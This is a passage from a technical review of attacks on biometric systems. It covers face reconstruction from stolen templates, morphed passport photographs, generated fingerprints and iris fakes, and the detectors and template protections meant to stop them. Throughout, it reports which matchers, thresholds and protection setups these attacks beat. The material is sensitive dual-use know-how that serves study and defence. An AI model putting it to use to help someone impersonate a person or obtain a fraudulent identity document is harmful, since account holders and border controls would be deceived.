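Reconstructed faces are harder to match to photographs of the person at other ages. Shen and colleagues reconstructed faces from ArcFace templates using a convolutional network, not a diffusion model, which generated the eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately and then combined them. They tested the results with ElasticFace, which was not used in training. On LFW, at an FMR of 0.1%, ElasticFace accepted 99.4% of the reconstructions against the source photograph and 94.1% against other photographs of the person. On AgeDB, which shows each person at different ages,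 it accepted 85.7% and 24.9%.

A single template seems to preserve how the person looked in one picture, and the generator has to fill in whatever the template leaves out. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues show reconstructions with the wrong age and a few with the wrong ethnicity, some of which still scored well. The missing information is not a problem for a thief who attacks the system the template came from, because that system compares the generated face with the same template.

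### How much the threshold matters

Han and colleagues' false match rate of 1% is 100 times the rate NIST permits, and the equal error rate that Wang and colleagues used is not a fixed standard. At their thresholds, randomly generated faces matched less than 1% of the time on LFW, but between 4% and 5% of the time for two of the models on CelebA-HQ. The generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, which may partly explain the higher rates there.

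Stricter thresholds hurt weak methods much more than strong ones. Shen and colleagues compared their network with three GAN methods, using ElasticFace as the matcher and other photographs of the targets from LFW. When the FMR was lowered from 1% to 0.1%, the GAN methods' success rates fell from 73–88% to 35–63%, while their own network's fell from 98.4% to 94.1%.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, used an FMR of 0.1% in all their tests. Like Han and colleagues, they translated stolen templates into inputs for an existing diffusion model trained on 42 million face pictures. The matchers accepted 98.6% to 100% of the reconstructions made from their own templates on a collection of pictures from mobile devices, 67.1% to 95.7% on LFW, and 78.4% to 86.4% on AgeDB.

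They then used templates from ArcFace to attack five other matchers. The table shows those results next to the rate at which the same matchers accept genuine photographs, also at an FMR of 0.1%.

| Matcher | Genuine, LFW | Reconstructed, LFW | Genuine, AgeDB | Reconstructed, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 92.4% | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 73.4% | 96.9% | 74.5% |
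| HRNet | 78.4% | 76.2% | 96.2% | 67.8% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 52.5% | 93.9% | 75.2% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 86.7% | 97.1% | 78.3% |

On LFW, the reconstructions were accepted almost as often as real photographs of the account holder. RepVGG accepted only about half of them, but it also rejected 42% of genuine attempts. The comparison probably overstates the attack's success somewhat, because a genuine attempt involves two different photographs, whereas the researchers reconstructed each face from the enrolled template. Still, an operator can't expect a stricter threshold to help much on a matcher of this kind, since a setting that rejects most of the fakes also rejects most of the genuine users.

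The same study found that more accurate recognition models were more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a system that is very good at matching identities may be inherently vulnerable. The reasoning is that a model becomes more accurate by putting more of what distinguishes a person into the template, and an attacker who steals the template can recover that information. FaceNet's resistance fits this explanation, but four models are too few to confirm it.

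None of these studies measured inversion at NIST's false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The best methods succeeded only slightly less often at 0.1% than at 1%, which suggests that many reconstructions would also pass at the stricter level. But the drop could be steeper there, and small datasets have too few comparisons between different people to set such a threshold reliably.

### Attacks without a leaked template

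An attacker who has a photograph of the target does not need a template. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used a diffusion model, guided partly by text descriptions, to alter a photograph of one person until matchers took it for another. They tested 1,000 pairs of people from each of two collections on four matchers at an FMR of 1%, and never used a matcher to make the images they tested on it. On average the matchers accepted 85.9% of the altered photographs. FaceNet accepted 63.4%, and the other three between 88.8% and 96.2%. The best earlier diffusion method in their comparison averaged 82.9%. Each altered photograph still looked much like the first person while matching the second. Attackers also blend photographs to get this effect.

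In that experiment's baseline, unaltered photographs of the wrong person matched 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% of the time for MobileFace on CelebA-HQ, although the nominal FMR was 1%. Each collection supplied only five target faces, each used in 200 pairs, so one target that the matcher often confuses with other people could shift the average considerably. Success rates on a wider range of targets might be higher or lower.

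Some services return similarity scores that an attacker can use in place of the template. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, assume that the attacker can only submit pictures and see how similar the system finds each one to the target. Their method, which is not a diffusion model, uses these scores to improve a face gradually and needs around 40,000 of them per person.

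The results are reported as verification accuracy, the share of correct decisions over pairs of the same and of different people, with the threshold chosen to maximise it. On LFW, FaceNet reached 92.2% accuracy with faces reconstructed from ArcFace's scores, against 99.2% with real photographs. If half the pairs show the same person, as is usual in this test, FaceNet accepted at least 84% of the reconstructions, since even if it rejected every pair of different people, the acceptance rate would be 2 × 0.922 − 1 = 0.844. The corresponding FMR is unknown, so the accuracy is hard to compare with the other results. In practice, the main obstacle is the number of queries the attack needs. A login page that locks after five or ten failures would stop it almost at once, but a photo comparison service that returns exact scores without a query limit would not.

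### Commercial services and cameras

There is little evidence on commercial products. Han and colleagues write that their faces can bypass Face++, a commercial face comparison service, but they support this only with confidence scores for a few sample faces and give no threshold or success rate. Ahmadieh and Karimian submitted 100 pairs from each collection to the same service. They report the distribution of scores, but not the share of pairs that a customer of the service would have accepted. High scores show that the effect extends to a matcher whose design the researchers did not know, but they don't show how often a login would succeed.

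None of the inversion studies described here tested a reconstructed face in front of a camera. A camera adds blur, glare and colour changes, which could push a borderline face below the threshold, and the face would also have to pass PAD. Han and colleagues ran their images through one anti-spoofing model, published in 2017, which easily rejected the blurred faces from an older convolutional method. But they gave it image files, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle prints and screens.

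Researchers can measure the camera's effect by testing the same face as an original file and as a photographed copy. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) did this with master faces, which are generated faces meant to match many people at once, like the wolves of Une and colleagues. The experimenters printed two master faces or displayed them on a screen, photographed the copies in ordinary room conditions, and compared their false match rates with those of the original files. The design would also suit template inversion, but the master-face results do not show how well that attack would work, because a master face targets whichever accounts match it, while template inversion builds a face from one person's template.

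Template inversion also requires a leak, but this doesn't affect how well the attack works once a leak has happened. Wang and colleagues list five leaks of biometric data, including a breach of the Biostar 2 system in Britain and one at a contractor for the Indian police and military. If photographs leak, an attacker doesn't need inversion.

### Protecting templates

Since the template carries the identity, the direct remedy is to store it in a form a thief can't use. Some systems use encryption that still allows templates to be compared, which Han and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. Others transform the template with a secret. PolyProtect applies polynomials with different coefficients for each user, MLP-Hash passes the template through a network with random weights and converts the output to zeros and ones, and SlerpFace rotates the template towards random noise.

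Han and colleagues attacked all three methods. They applied each one to templates from the HFCF model and trained their translator on protected templates. The table gives the share of faces each matcher accepted at an FMR of 1%. The first row is the baseline without translation.

| Template from HFCF | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no translation | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
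| Unprotected | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| MLP-Hash, one secret for all users | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace reduced the attack's success nearly to the baseline for three of the four matchers, but not for MobileFace. In the same experiment, a GAN method attacking MLP-Hash got 66.8% of its faces past MobileFace and under 1% past each of the others. Faces that only one matcher recognises probably contain little of the real person, so MobileFace may accept generated faces of a certain type too readily, which would still leave an operator who used it exposed.

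MLP-Hash appears to have failed, but the test weakened it. The method requires a separate secret for each user, and Han and colleagues used the same random seed for everyone. The translator could therefore learn the effect of that one secret from its training examples and apply what it learned to the stolen templates. The result is a fair warning about systems that share a secret across users and let attackers produce protected templates with it, but it does not show that MLP-Hash fails when each user has their own secret. The experiment also does not report how often the protected systems reject genuine users, so it does not show whether protection makes the systems less accurate for them.

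Splitting a template among several servers gives partial protection. When Han and colleagues reconstructed faces from less than 30% of the numbers in a template from IRSE50, ArcFace still accepted 32.5% of the reconstructions, compared with 76.1% for the full template. They also tested Fawkes, a program that adds faint changes to photographs to mislead recognition models. Applying it before enrolment reduced acceptance by ArcFace from 76.1% to 27.9%, but reduced acceptance by MobileFace only from 99.2% to 97.0%.

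Another approach is to keep face templates only where the task requires them. A fraud team that looks for reused backgrounds or edited documents can compare pictures without identifying the people in them. *From Measurement to Mitigation*, by researchers at the identity verification company Persona, examined CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, four general image encoders often used for such work. These encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers, as a face recognition model does, but they were not trained to tell people apart.

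Four inversion methods, including DiffMI, were applied to 100 or 200 target faces per encoder. Faces reconstructed from the templates of recognition models passed verification 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. Those reconstructed from general encoders passed 0% to 9% of the time. The thresholds were set at the equal error rate, so chance could account for some of that 9%.

They also tried to remove what identity remained. They averaged each person's vectors, which cancels most of the variation in pose, lighting and background, and found the directions in which these averages differ from one another. If the columns of a matrix U are the strongest of those directions, each at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

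z′ = (I − UUᵀ) z,

rescaled to length one, where I is the identity matrix. The multiplication deletes the part of z that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. For CLIP the researchers deleted 192 directions out of 512.

To measure the effect, they trained a simple verifier to recognise people from the vectors and set its threshold for a target FMR of 1 in 10,000. With sixteen training pictures of each person, the verifier recognised 19.8% of genuine pairs from CLIP's vectors on one collection and 14.1% on another. After the removal, it recognised 13.0% and 2.3%. With ArcFace's templates, it recognised 94.0% and 79.6%. The figures for the first collection are approximate because it had only about 6,400 comparisons between strangers, too few to confirm an FMR of 1 in 10,000. After the removal, CLIP and the two DINO encoders kept at least 93% of their accuracy at classifying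 ordinary images, while SSCD, which is built to detect copies, kept about 83% to 85%.

The removal made no material difference to inversion. One inversion method's success rate went from 7.0% to 8.5% for DINOv2 and from 9.0% to 5.5% for SSCD. These changes look like noise around an already low rate. The researchers did not apply the technique to face matchers, and it could not protect one, because it deletes the directions a matcher needs to tell its users apart.

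## Laboratory tests of blended identity photographs

A face morph is one portrait that blends photographs of two people so that it resembles both. Template inversion targets an existing account, whereas a morph is used earlier, when an authority issues an identity document. Many countries let passport applicants supply their own photograph instead of taking it under supervision. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes how an official may compare the morph with the applicant and see a good likeness, so the authority stores the picture in the chip of a new passport. Both people can then travel on that passport.

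At the border, every check works as intended. The passport is authentic, PAD detects a live person at the camera, and the matcher correctly detects that person's resemblance to the stored portrait. Police at Ljubljana airport found more than 40 such cases in twelve months, according to Busch's slides *Face Image Morphing* (2022).

### Why an accurate matcher accepts a morph

A matcher has to accept a traveller whose passport photograph is nine years old, so it must tolerate some distance between two templates of the same person. A morph exploits that tolerance from both sides. If the templates of two people have a cosine similarity of s, a template exactly halfway between them has a similarity to each of

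√((1 + s) / 2).

For two strangers, s is close to 0, so the halfway template's similarity to each person is about 0.71. A matcher with a threshold of 0.4, for example, would accept it for both. Rejecting it would take a threshold above 0.71, which many genuine travellers would probably fail. If the two people look somewhat alike, with s = 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.81. These values are the best any single picture could achieve against both people, and real morphs seldom land exactly halfway.

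In *Find the Differences*, Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2026) reach the same conclusion from experiments. They find that current thresholds inherently leave face recognition systems vulnerable to morphs, and that this explains the trade-off between performance on normal photographs and resistance to morphs.

Results from NIST, which runs a continuing public evaluation of morph detectors and matchers, fit this account. At a workshop in May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST showed graphs in which the miss rates of five leading vendors' matchers on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Ngan hopes the problem may disappear if developers learn to separate twins. That would require matchers to tolerate much less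 difference between photographs without rejecting genuine users. *MorphGuard* (2025) instead trains the matcher specifically to resist morphs.

### Measuring attack potential

A morph that matches both people once, on one matcher, may fail on the next trip or at another country's border. The usual measure of its danger is therefore the morphing attack potential (MAP), which the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 recommends. For each morph and each matcher, the tester counts how many photographs of the first person the matcher accepts, does the same for the second person, and keeps the smaller count. Then

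MAP[r, c] = the share of morphs whose smaller count is at least r on at least c matchers.

Suppose a tester has three matchers and three photographs of each of the two people blended in a morph. The first matcher accepts three photographs of one person and two of the other, the second accepts two and one, and the third accepts three and none. The smaller counts for the three matchers are 2, 1 and 0. The morph counts toward MAP[2, 1] and MAP[1, 2], but not toward MAP[2, 2] or MAP[1, 3].

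A high value at large r means that the morph works reliably, and a high value at large c means that it works across systems. The c = 1 column can overstate an attacker's chance against one known matcher, because it counts a morph that deceives any of the matchers. The column for all matchers gives a lower bound on that chance. Most of the studies below set the FMR at 0.1%, which Di Domenico and colleagues call the reference operating point for electronic travel documents.

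NIST uses a simpler measure at a stricter threshold. Its *FATE MORPH* page defines a matcher's vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Diffusion morphs and their predecessors

Landmark methods match points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, then warp both faces to a common shape and mix their pixels. They preserve both identities well but can leave ghostly outlines around the hair, nostrils and pupils. GAN and diffusion methods mix the model's internal representations of the two faces and generate a new face from the result. This avoids ghosting, but the new face may lose some likeness to one or both people.

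*MorDIFF* (2023), one of the first papers on diffusion morphs, used a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a face as numbers and rebuilds it by denoising. It found that its morphs were highly effective against face matchers compared with other kinds. *DiM* (2024), a method from Clarkson University, outperformed earlier GAN morphs and produced more realistic pictures. Landmark morphs were still considered the most dangerous kind.

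In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared a newer diffusion method, also called StableMorph, with two landmark methods, two GAN methods and MorDIFF. They made morphs from 1,222 pairs of people in FRLL, a collection of studio portraits of 102 people, and 2,500 pairs from 135 people in a second collection, FRGC. They tested four openly available matchers with three verification attempts per person at an FMR of 0.1%. On FRLL, StableMorph's attack potential was slightly lower than that of the older methods. On FRGC, its attack potential fell much less than theirs as the number of matchers a morph had to deceive increased.

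The main difference was in image quality. StableMorph's pictures averaged 85 on a standard score of overall face quality in both collections, while the genuine photographs averaged 57 and 62. StableMorph's pictures also scored better on sharpness and three other quality measures. Quality matters because online passport services increasingly reject poor pictures automatically, and some morph detectors treat poor quality as a warning sign. But a detector could in principle also learn to treat scores far above those of typical genuine photographs as a clue.

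Two features of the test probably favoured the morphs. Kabbani and colleagues paired people whom the ArcFace matcher scored as similar, as a careful criminal might, so the results do not apply to random pairs. They also made the morphs from ten photographs of each person, and FRLL contains only ten per person, so the verification attempts on that collection probably reused some of those pictures. On the other hand, they generated the morphs in bulk, and a few had obvious defects, such as a hand in front of the face. An applicant would discard those pictures.

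Di Domenico and colleagues at the University of Bologna tested their own morphing method on three commercial matchers. The method uses Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from an ArcFace template. They compared it with landmark methods on FEI, which has photographs of 200 real people, and MONOT, which has artificial portraits of 254 nonexistent people. The table shows the share of morphs that deceived at least one, at least two or all three matchers at an FMR of 0.1%, with one verification photograph per person.

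| Collection and method | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEI, diffusion | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| FEI, seven landmark methods | 97.3–99.7% | 89.9–98.9% | 70.2–95.9% |
| MONOT, diffusion | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| MONOT, six landmark methods | 89.3–94.2% | 78.3–86.7% | 55.8–74.0% |

The diffusion method beat every landmark method on real faces, but on artificial faces three landmark methods did better against all three matchers. In a further test on MONOT with ten more natural pictures of each person, 84.3% of the diffusion morphs matched all ten pictures of both people on all three matchers. Arc2Face had also generated those ten pictures, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

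A more realistic test used 612 pictures of 60 people, taken at real automated border gates at six sites, including Lisbon and Athens airports. Against six matchers, three of them commercial, the diffusion method had a higher attack potential than three other deep-learning methods and three retouched versions of a landmark method. So the better diffusion methods are now as effective against matchers as landmark morphs, and more effective in some tests.

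Two later studies found similar results. Chettaoui, Caldeira and colleagues (2026), in *DCMorph*, report that their diffusion morphs had the highest success rates of the methods compared, on four matchers and at both thresholds tested. Rizwan, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *MorphUNet*, report that 91.9% of their morphs on FEI and 88.6% on FRLL deceived at least three of six matchers, a higher share than for StableMorph, MorDIFF or a GAN method. Both groups compared their own method with others, as is usual in this field, and researchers are likely to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

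### Detection from a single photograph

A passport office that receives a photograph by post or upload has no trusted image to compare it with, so its software must check for morphing using that photograph alone. The new standard defines versions of APCER and BPCER for these detectors. MACER, the miss rate, is the share of morphs that pass, and BSCER, the false alarm rate, is the share of genuine photographs flagged. The equal error rate (EER) is the point where the two rates are equal.

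One family of detectors looks at how detail is distributed in a picture. In natural photographs, the strength S of the pattern at spatial frequency f falls off steadily as f increases, so that a plot of log S against log f is close to a straight line. Warping, blending and artificial generation disturb the line at the medium and high frequencies that carry fine detail. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *FD-MAD*, fit a line to each picture and keep the residual,

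r(f) = log S(f) − (a + b log f),

where a and b are the line's intercept and slope. They do this for the whole face and separately for the eyes, nose and mouth, and train simple classifiers on the results.

Their training collection, SMDD, consists of artificial faces and of morphs that one landmark program made from such faces. The detector was therefore not trained on GAN morphs, diffusion morphs, or morphs from any other landmark program. In a second study, *SRL-MAD*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) trained a one-class detector on only the unmorphed faces from SMDD. It flags any picture whose frequency residuals depart from the norm for those faces. They compared it with other detectors, including SelfMAD++, which trains on simulated traces of morphing, and MADation, which adapts the image encoder CLIP and trains on the SMDD morphs.

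The table gives each study's range of EERs across morphing programs and photo collections. None of the four detectors was trained on GAN or diffusion morphs, although the artificial faces in SMDD came from StyleGAN2, a GAN that also made some of the test morphs.

| Detector | Landmark morphs | GAN morphs | Diffusion morphs (MorDIFF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-MAD | 0–18.4% | 2.5–9.3% | 0% |
| SRL-MAD | 0–16.5% | 1.9–13.0% | 0% |
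| SelfMAD++ | 0–3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| MADation | 1.5–27.9% | 19.6–21.7% | 24.0% |

Three of the four detectors separated the diffusion morphs from genuine photographs perfectly, even though they had never trained on diffusion morphs. This is good evidence that the diffusion autoencoder in MorDIFF leaves a strong trace, but MorDIFF is the only diffusion method in the table and dates from 2023. The test is also small. The error rates on FRLL move in steps of 0.49%, which implies about 204 genuine photographs. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs on average would flag none in a sample of 204 about one time in eight.

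Unfamiliar kinds of morph explain only part of the variation. SRL-MAD had an EER of 1.9% on morphs that StyleGAN2 made from one photo collection and 13.0% on morphs it made from another. For one landmark program, the figures were 16.5% and 0.1%. The camera, lighting and processing of the original photographs therefore seem to matter as much as the morphing method. Training details matter too. The FD-MAD study lists a version of MADation with an EER of 1.1% on the MorDIFF morphs, against 24.0% in the SRL-MAD study.

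An EER also doesn't show how many genuine photographs a detector flags when it is set to miss very few morphs. FD-MAD's EER was 7.2% on morphs from MIPGAN-II, a GAN method, but when Paulo and colleagues set the threshold so that it missed only 1% of these morphs, it flagged every genuine photograph. On average over five kinds of morph, excluding MorDIFF, catching 99% of the morphs meant flagging 40% of genuine applicants.

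*R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) tested the opposite situation, with familiar generators and unfamiliar photographs. Its detector also starts from CLIP, and uses measurements of fine texture to adjust how CLIP processes each picture. The training and test sets used the same seven morphing methods but different people and cameras. The EER was between 4.0% and 7.1% on FRLL, and between 15.3% and 20.2% on MS40, another collection of studio portraits. At a miss rate of 5%, the detector flagged 29% to 40% of the genuine MS40 photographs. All nine earlier detectors in the comparison had higher EERs, and some did no better than guessing. Since the generators were the same, the change of photographs alone was enough to cause these errors.

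*Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports a lower average EER, 3.58%, over six generators, including two diffusion methods. Its ArcFace-based detector was trained on a mixture of landmark and deep-learning morphs from several passport-style collections. Such broad training probably helps, but the result does not show how the detector would handle future generators.

Most of these experiments used digital files. When Ramachandra removed the fine-texture measurements, the EER on FRLL rose from 4.9% to 15.8%, so the detector depends heavily on detail that printing and scanning would blur. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) finds that single-image detectors are fragile after printing and scanning. A printed morph could pass a detector that catches the original file, though Ramachandra could fairly reply that this doesn't apply in the many countries that now accept only digital photographs.

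### How often diffusion morphs escape

Detection results on newer diffusion morphs are much worse than the perfect scores on MorDIFF. Rizwan and colleagues report that when they trained a detector on one photo collection and tested it on another, it missed 99.6% of MorphUNet's morphs on FEI and 94.6% on FRLL. Chettaoui and colleagues also found their morphs difficult for current detectors. Kabbani and colleagues argue that StableMorph's sharp, clean pictures should be harder to detect, but they measured image quality and did not run a morph detector.

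Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports a similar figure. Kiran Raja, a co-author of the StableMorph study, told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect, "reaching up to 99.8 percent" in tests. The article does not say what the percentage measures, so it should not be read as the rate at which diffusion morphs escape detection. Nor does the article identify the detector or say how many genuine photographs it flagged. Raja advised including diffusion morphs in training data, which suggests that the detector had not been trained on any. MorphUNet's results show that a miss rate of that size is possible under unfavourable conditions, while the MorDIFF results show that other diffusion morphs are easy to detect.

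### Comparison with a live face

Differential detectors compare the passport portrait with a live picture, which can be trusted because the border gate's own camera takes it. They can look for a mismatch in identity that is too small for the matcher to reject but too large for two pictures of one person. Kelly and colleagues argue that face recognition and differential detection are therefore very similar tasks. Demorphing instead tries to reconstruct the second person's face from the passport portrait, using the live picture, and NIST now tests this as a separate task. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) uses changes in template similarity as its signal.

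Differential and single-image detection tend to miss different kinds of morph. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) used a general-purpose image-and-text model to compare the two pictures. The model missed 23 of 40 landmark morphs, but none of 40 GAN morphs and none of 40 diffusion morphs, for an overall miss rate of 19.2%. The samples are small, but they suggest that diffusion morphs, the newest kind, are not always the hardest to detect.

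NIST provides the most independent evidence, because developers submit their software and NIST runs it on morphs it collected itself. Its latest published update, in January 2026, added one new algorithm, and NIST has recently added morphs from two diffusion methods. Its summary table ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. Ngan told the workshop that one of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs at a looser false alarm rate of 1%. NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2020) had reported miss rates above 88% at the same false alarm rate. The mix of morphs has changed since then, so the comparison is only approximate, but the improvement is probably real. Ngan also said that single-image detectors still generalise poorly to new kinds of morph.

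Even a 1% false alarm rate would flag many genuine travellers at a busy border. If 100 of a million travellers carried a morph, the detector would catch 72 of them and also flag about 10,000 people with genuine photographs, or roughly 139 for each morph it caught. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, it would flag about 3,000 people with genuine photographs but miss more morphs. Ngan therefore suggests running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. In *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, Ngan and Grother (2025) judge that some detectors are accurate enough to be useful, but say that trusted photo capture would reduce the threat far more.

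At passport renewal, an authority that already holds many photographs can also search its whole database for the new picture. A morph may produce high scores for two different people. Ngan described the first results of this approach as promising but gave no error rate.

### Border officers

People are an unreliable backup. Researchers have tested more than 570 people, including border guards, document examiners and specialists in comparing faces. When participants could compare the document portrait with a trusted picture, border guards were right 64.7% of the time on average and face comparison experts 72.6%, according to EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026), a summary from an EU- and UK-funded research project. If half the cases were morphs, guessing would score 50%, and a detector that catches 72% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs would score 85.5%. The comparison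 between people and the detector is rough because the images were different.

Training seems to help only a little. David Robertson, a psychologist at the University of Strathclyde, told the workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved this by only 10 percent, Biometric Update reports, and studies found that people whose jobs involve checking faces did no better than the public. But in the tests with more than 570 people, the face comparison experts did better than the border guards, so specialised experience may help. Robertson recommends choosing border staff for their natural ability to recognise unfamiliar faces, because that ability varies widely between people.

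## Laboratory tests with fingerprints, irises, voices and heart signals

Unlike the face experiments, research on other traits seldom tests a diffusion model against a matcher at a stated false match rate (FMR). Much of it uses GANs, and much of it aims to produce artificial training data. Researchers therefore often measure whether a sample looks genuine, or whether two generated samples match each other, rather than whether a sample would give someone access to an account.

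### Fingerprints

Most fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A phone's sensor is smaller than a fingertip, so the phone compares partial prints, and a small patch with few minutiae can match a stranger by chance. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2018) exploited this by training a GAN on fingerprint images and searching its outputs for single prints that matched as many people as possible, in effect inputs with a high wolf attack probability. In a test on partial prints, one such print matched about 77% of people at an FMR of 1%, about 23% at 0.1% and about 1% at 0.01%.

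Even the last figure is around a hundred times the FMR, but it would worry an operator much less. Strict thresholds work better against master prints than against faces reconstructed from stolen templates, because a master print contains no information about its victim and can match only by chance, which a strict threshold makes less likely.

Diffusion models for fingerprints mostly serve purposes other than impersonation. GenPrint, a leading one, first generates a clean print of a finger that does not exist, then redraws it as it would look when captured with a particular scanner or forensic powder. It is not a successor to DeepMasterPrints, which generated single images that each match many fingers, because it produces many images of the same finger. Its redrawing stage is still relevant to impersonation because it can also start from a real person's print.

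Hussein, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Intra-finger Variability of Diffusion-based Latent Fingerprint Generation*, tested how well GenPrint preserves a finger's identity when it generates new prints from a real one. They worked mainly with latent prints, the marks that police recover from surfaces such as glass or tape. They used the commercial matcher MegaMatcher, at a threshold that its maker associates with an FMR of about 0.01%, on fourteen combinations of surface and recovery technique. Real marks matched a clean print of the same finger 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the combination. Marks that GenPrint generated from a real clean print matched that print 89% to 99% of the time, a higher rate than real marks in thirteen of the fourteen combinations.

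The comparison favours the generated marks. A real mark comes from a separate touch and is often smudged or incomplete, while GenPrint was given the same image that the matcher compared its output with. An impersonator with that image would already have a picture that matches. The result shows that a diffusion model can change the appearance of a known print without losing the match, which could matter for a system that rejects exact copies of earlier samples, but it does not show that the model can supply a fingerprint the attacker lacks.

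Hussein and colleagues then looked at what the matching scores hide. They took 100 real prints whose minutiae human examiners had marked by hand, 50 of high quality and 50 of low, and had GenPrint make one new impression of each in a clean scanner style. They extracted the minutiae with software, corrected its mistakes by hand, and counted a minutia as kept if it lay within about the width of a ridge of where it should be. The two error rates are

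removal error = lost / (kept + lost), and addition error = invented / (kept + invented).

| Original print | Removal error | Addition error |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Low quality | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| All | 12.4% | 21.5% |

At the overall rates, a fingerprint with 40 minutiae would keep about 35 of them and gain 9 or 10 false ones. Hussein and colleagues describe the inconsistencies as few and say the process largely preserves identity. That seems fair for good originals but generous for poor ones, where nearly a third of the minutiae in the new image were false. Hussein and colleagues trace most of these errors to the step that cleans up the ridges before the diffusion model draws them, since that step can smooth away faint ridges or turn noise into false ones.

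GenPrint also drew ridges outside the area where the finger should have been. When it imitated the CrossMatch scanner, 30% of its prints departed substantially from the expected outline, compared with about 7% for three other scanners. CrossMatch scanners capture a larger area of the finger, and the model apparently filled the extra space to match that style.

Fingerprint matchers tolerate spurious and missing minutiae by design, because real impressions have them too, so a generated print can score high despite many false details. At a login, the matcher would probably accept such a print. A forensic examiner who trained on these images, however, would learn from false details.

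In *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation*, Abbas, Purnapatra and colleagues (2025) at Clarkson University trained two GANs, StyleGAN2-ADA and StyleGAN3, on 20,844 fingerprint images from 338 people. They generated 500 new fingers with each GAN and made three impressions of each finger by shifting, rotating and warping the image. They used VeriFinger, another commercial matcher, to compare the images at the threshold its maker recommends.

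| Prints compared | Same finger accepted | Different fingers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 94.5% | 0.0057% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 99.6% | 9.2% |
| StyleGAN3 | 99.5% | 1.4% |

The high acceptance in the first column of results is expected because the impressions are altered copies of one picture. In the other column, supposedly different generated fingers matched each other hundreds of times as often as real ones. The researchers had to raise the threshold from 48 to 282 for StyleGAN2-ADA and 132 for StyleGAN3 to bring the rate of these matches down to 0.01%. Abbas and colleagues take the high thresholds as a sign that genuine comparisons score well, and consider the generated fingers about as distinctive as real ones. A simpler explanation is that the generators often produced nearly the same finger again.

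Abbas and colleagues also compared every generated print with every real training print, about 31 million pairs for each generator. At the recommended threshold, 118 pairs matched for one generator and 155 for the other, at most 0.0005% of pairs. Real prints from different people matched each other more than ten times as often. A generated print would therefore be less likely to pass as a training subject's than a stranger's real print would. This is good for the privacy of the people in the training set, and it shows that a print can look realistic without being useful to an impostor.

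The same study generated pictures of fake fingers in eight materials, such as gelatine and wood glue, to train PAD. A detector trained on 3,000 real pictures correctly classified 97% of 1,000 test pictures, and adding the generated pictures raised this to 100%. A detector trained only on generated pictures got 52%, about the same as guessing. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the generators having learned from a different make of scanner than the one used for the test pictures. Neither fingerprint study tested its generated live prints against PAD or turned them into an object that a sensor could read.

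### Irises

An iris scanner photographs the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil in near-infrared light. LivDet-Iris, a recurring competition, tests whether software can tell genuine iris images from fakes. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the 2023 edition, the first to include images from GANs.

The organisers trained StyleGAN2-ADA and StyleGAN3 on 407,425 genuine iris images and stopped training at three stages to generate 6,000 images of low, medium and high quality. The test set combined these with 6,500 genuine images and 832 pictures of physical fakes, such as printed eyes, doll eyes and patterned contact lenses. The competitors did not know which fakes to expect. The organisers also trained detectors, with and without GAN images, and paid 300 people to judge 50 images each.

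| Judge | Genuine flagged | GAN, low quality, missed | GAN, medium, missed | GAN, high, missed | Printed eyes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IGD | 35.4% | 30.0% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 0.6% |
| Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture | 0.1% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 22.8% |
| Hochschule Darmstadt and IDVisionCenter | 42.3% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 1.5% |
| Organisers' DenseNet, no GAN images in training | 0.3% | 88.5% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
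| Organisers' DenseNet, GAN images in training | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| People | 38.4% | 33.2% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 30.1% |

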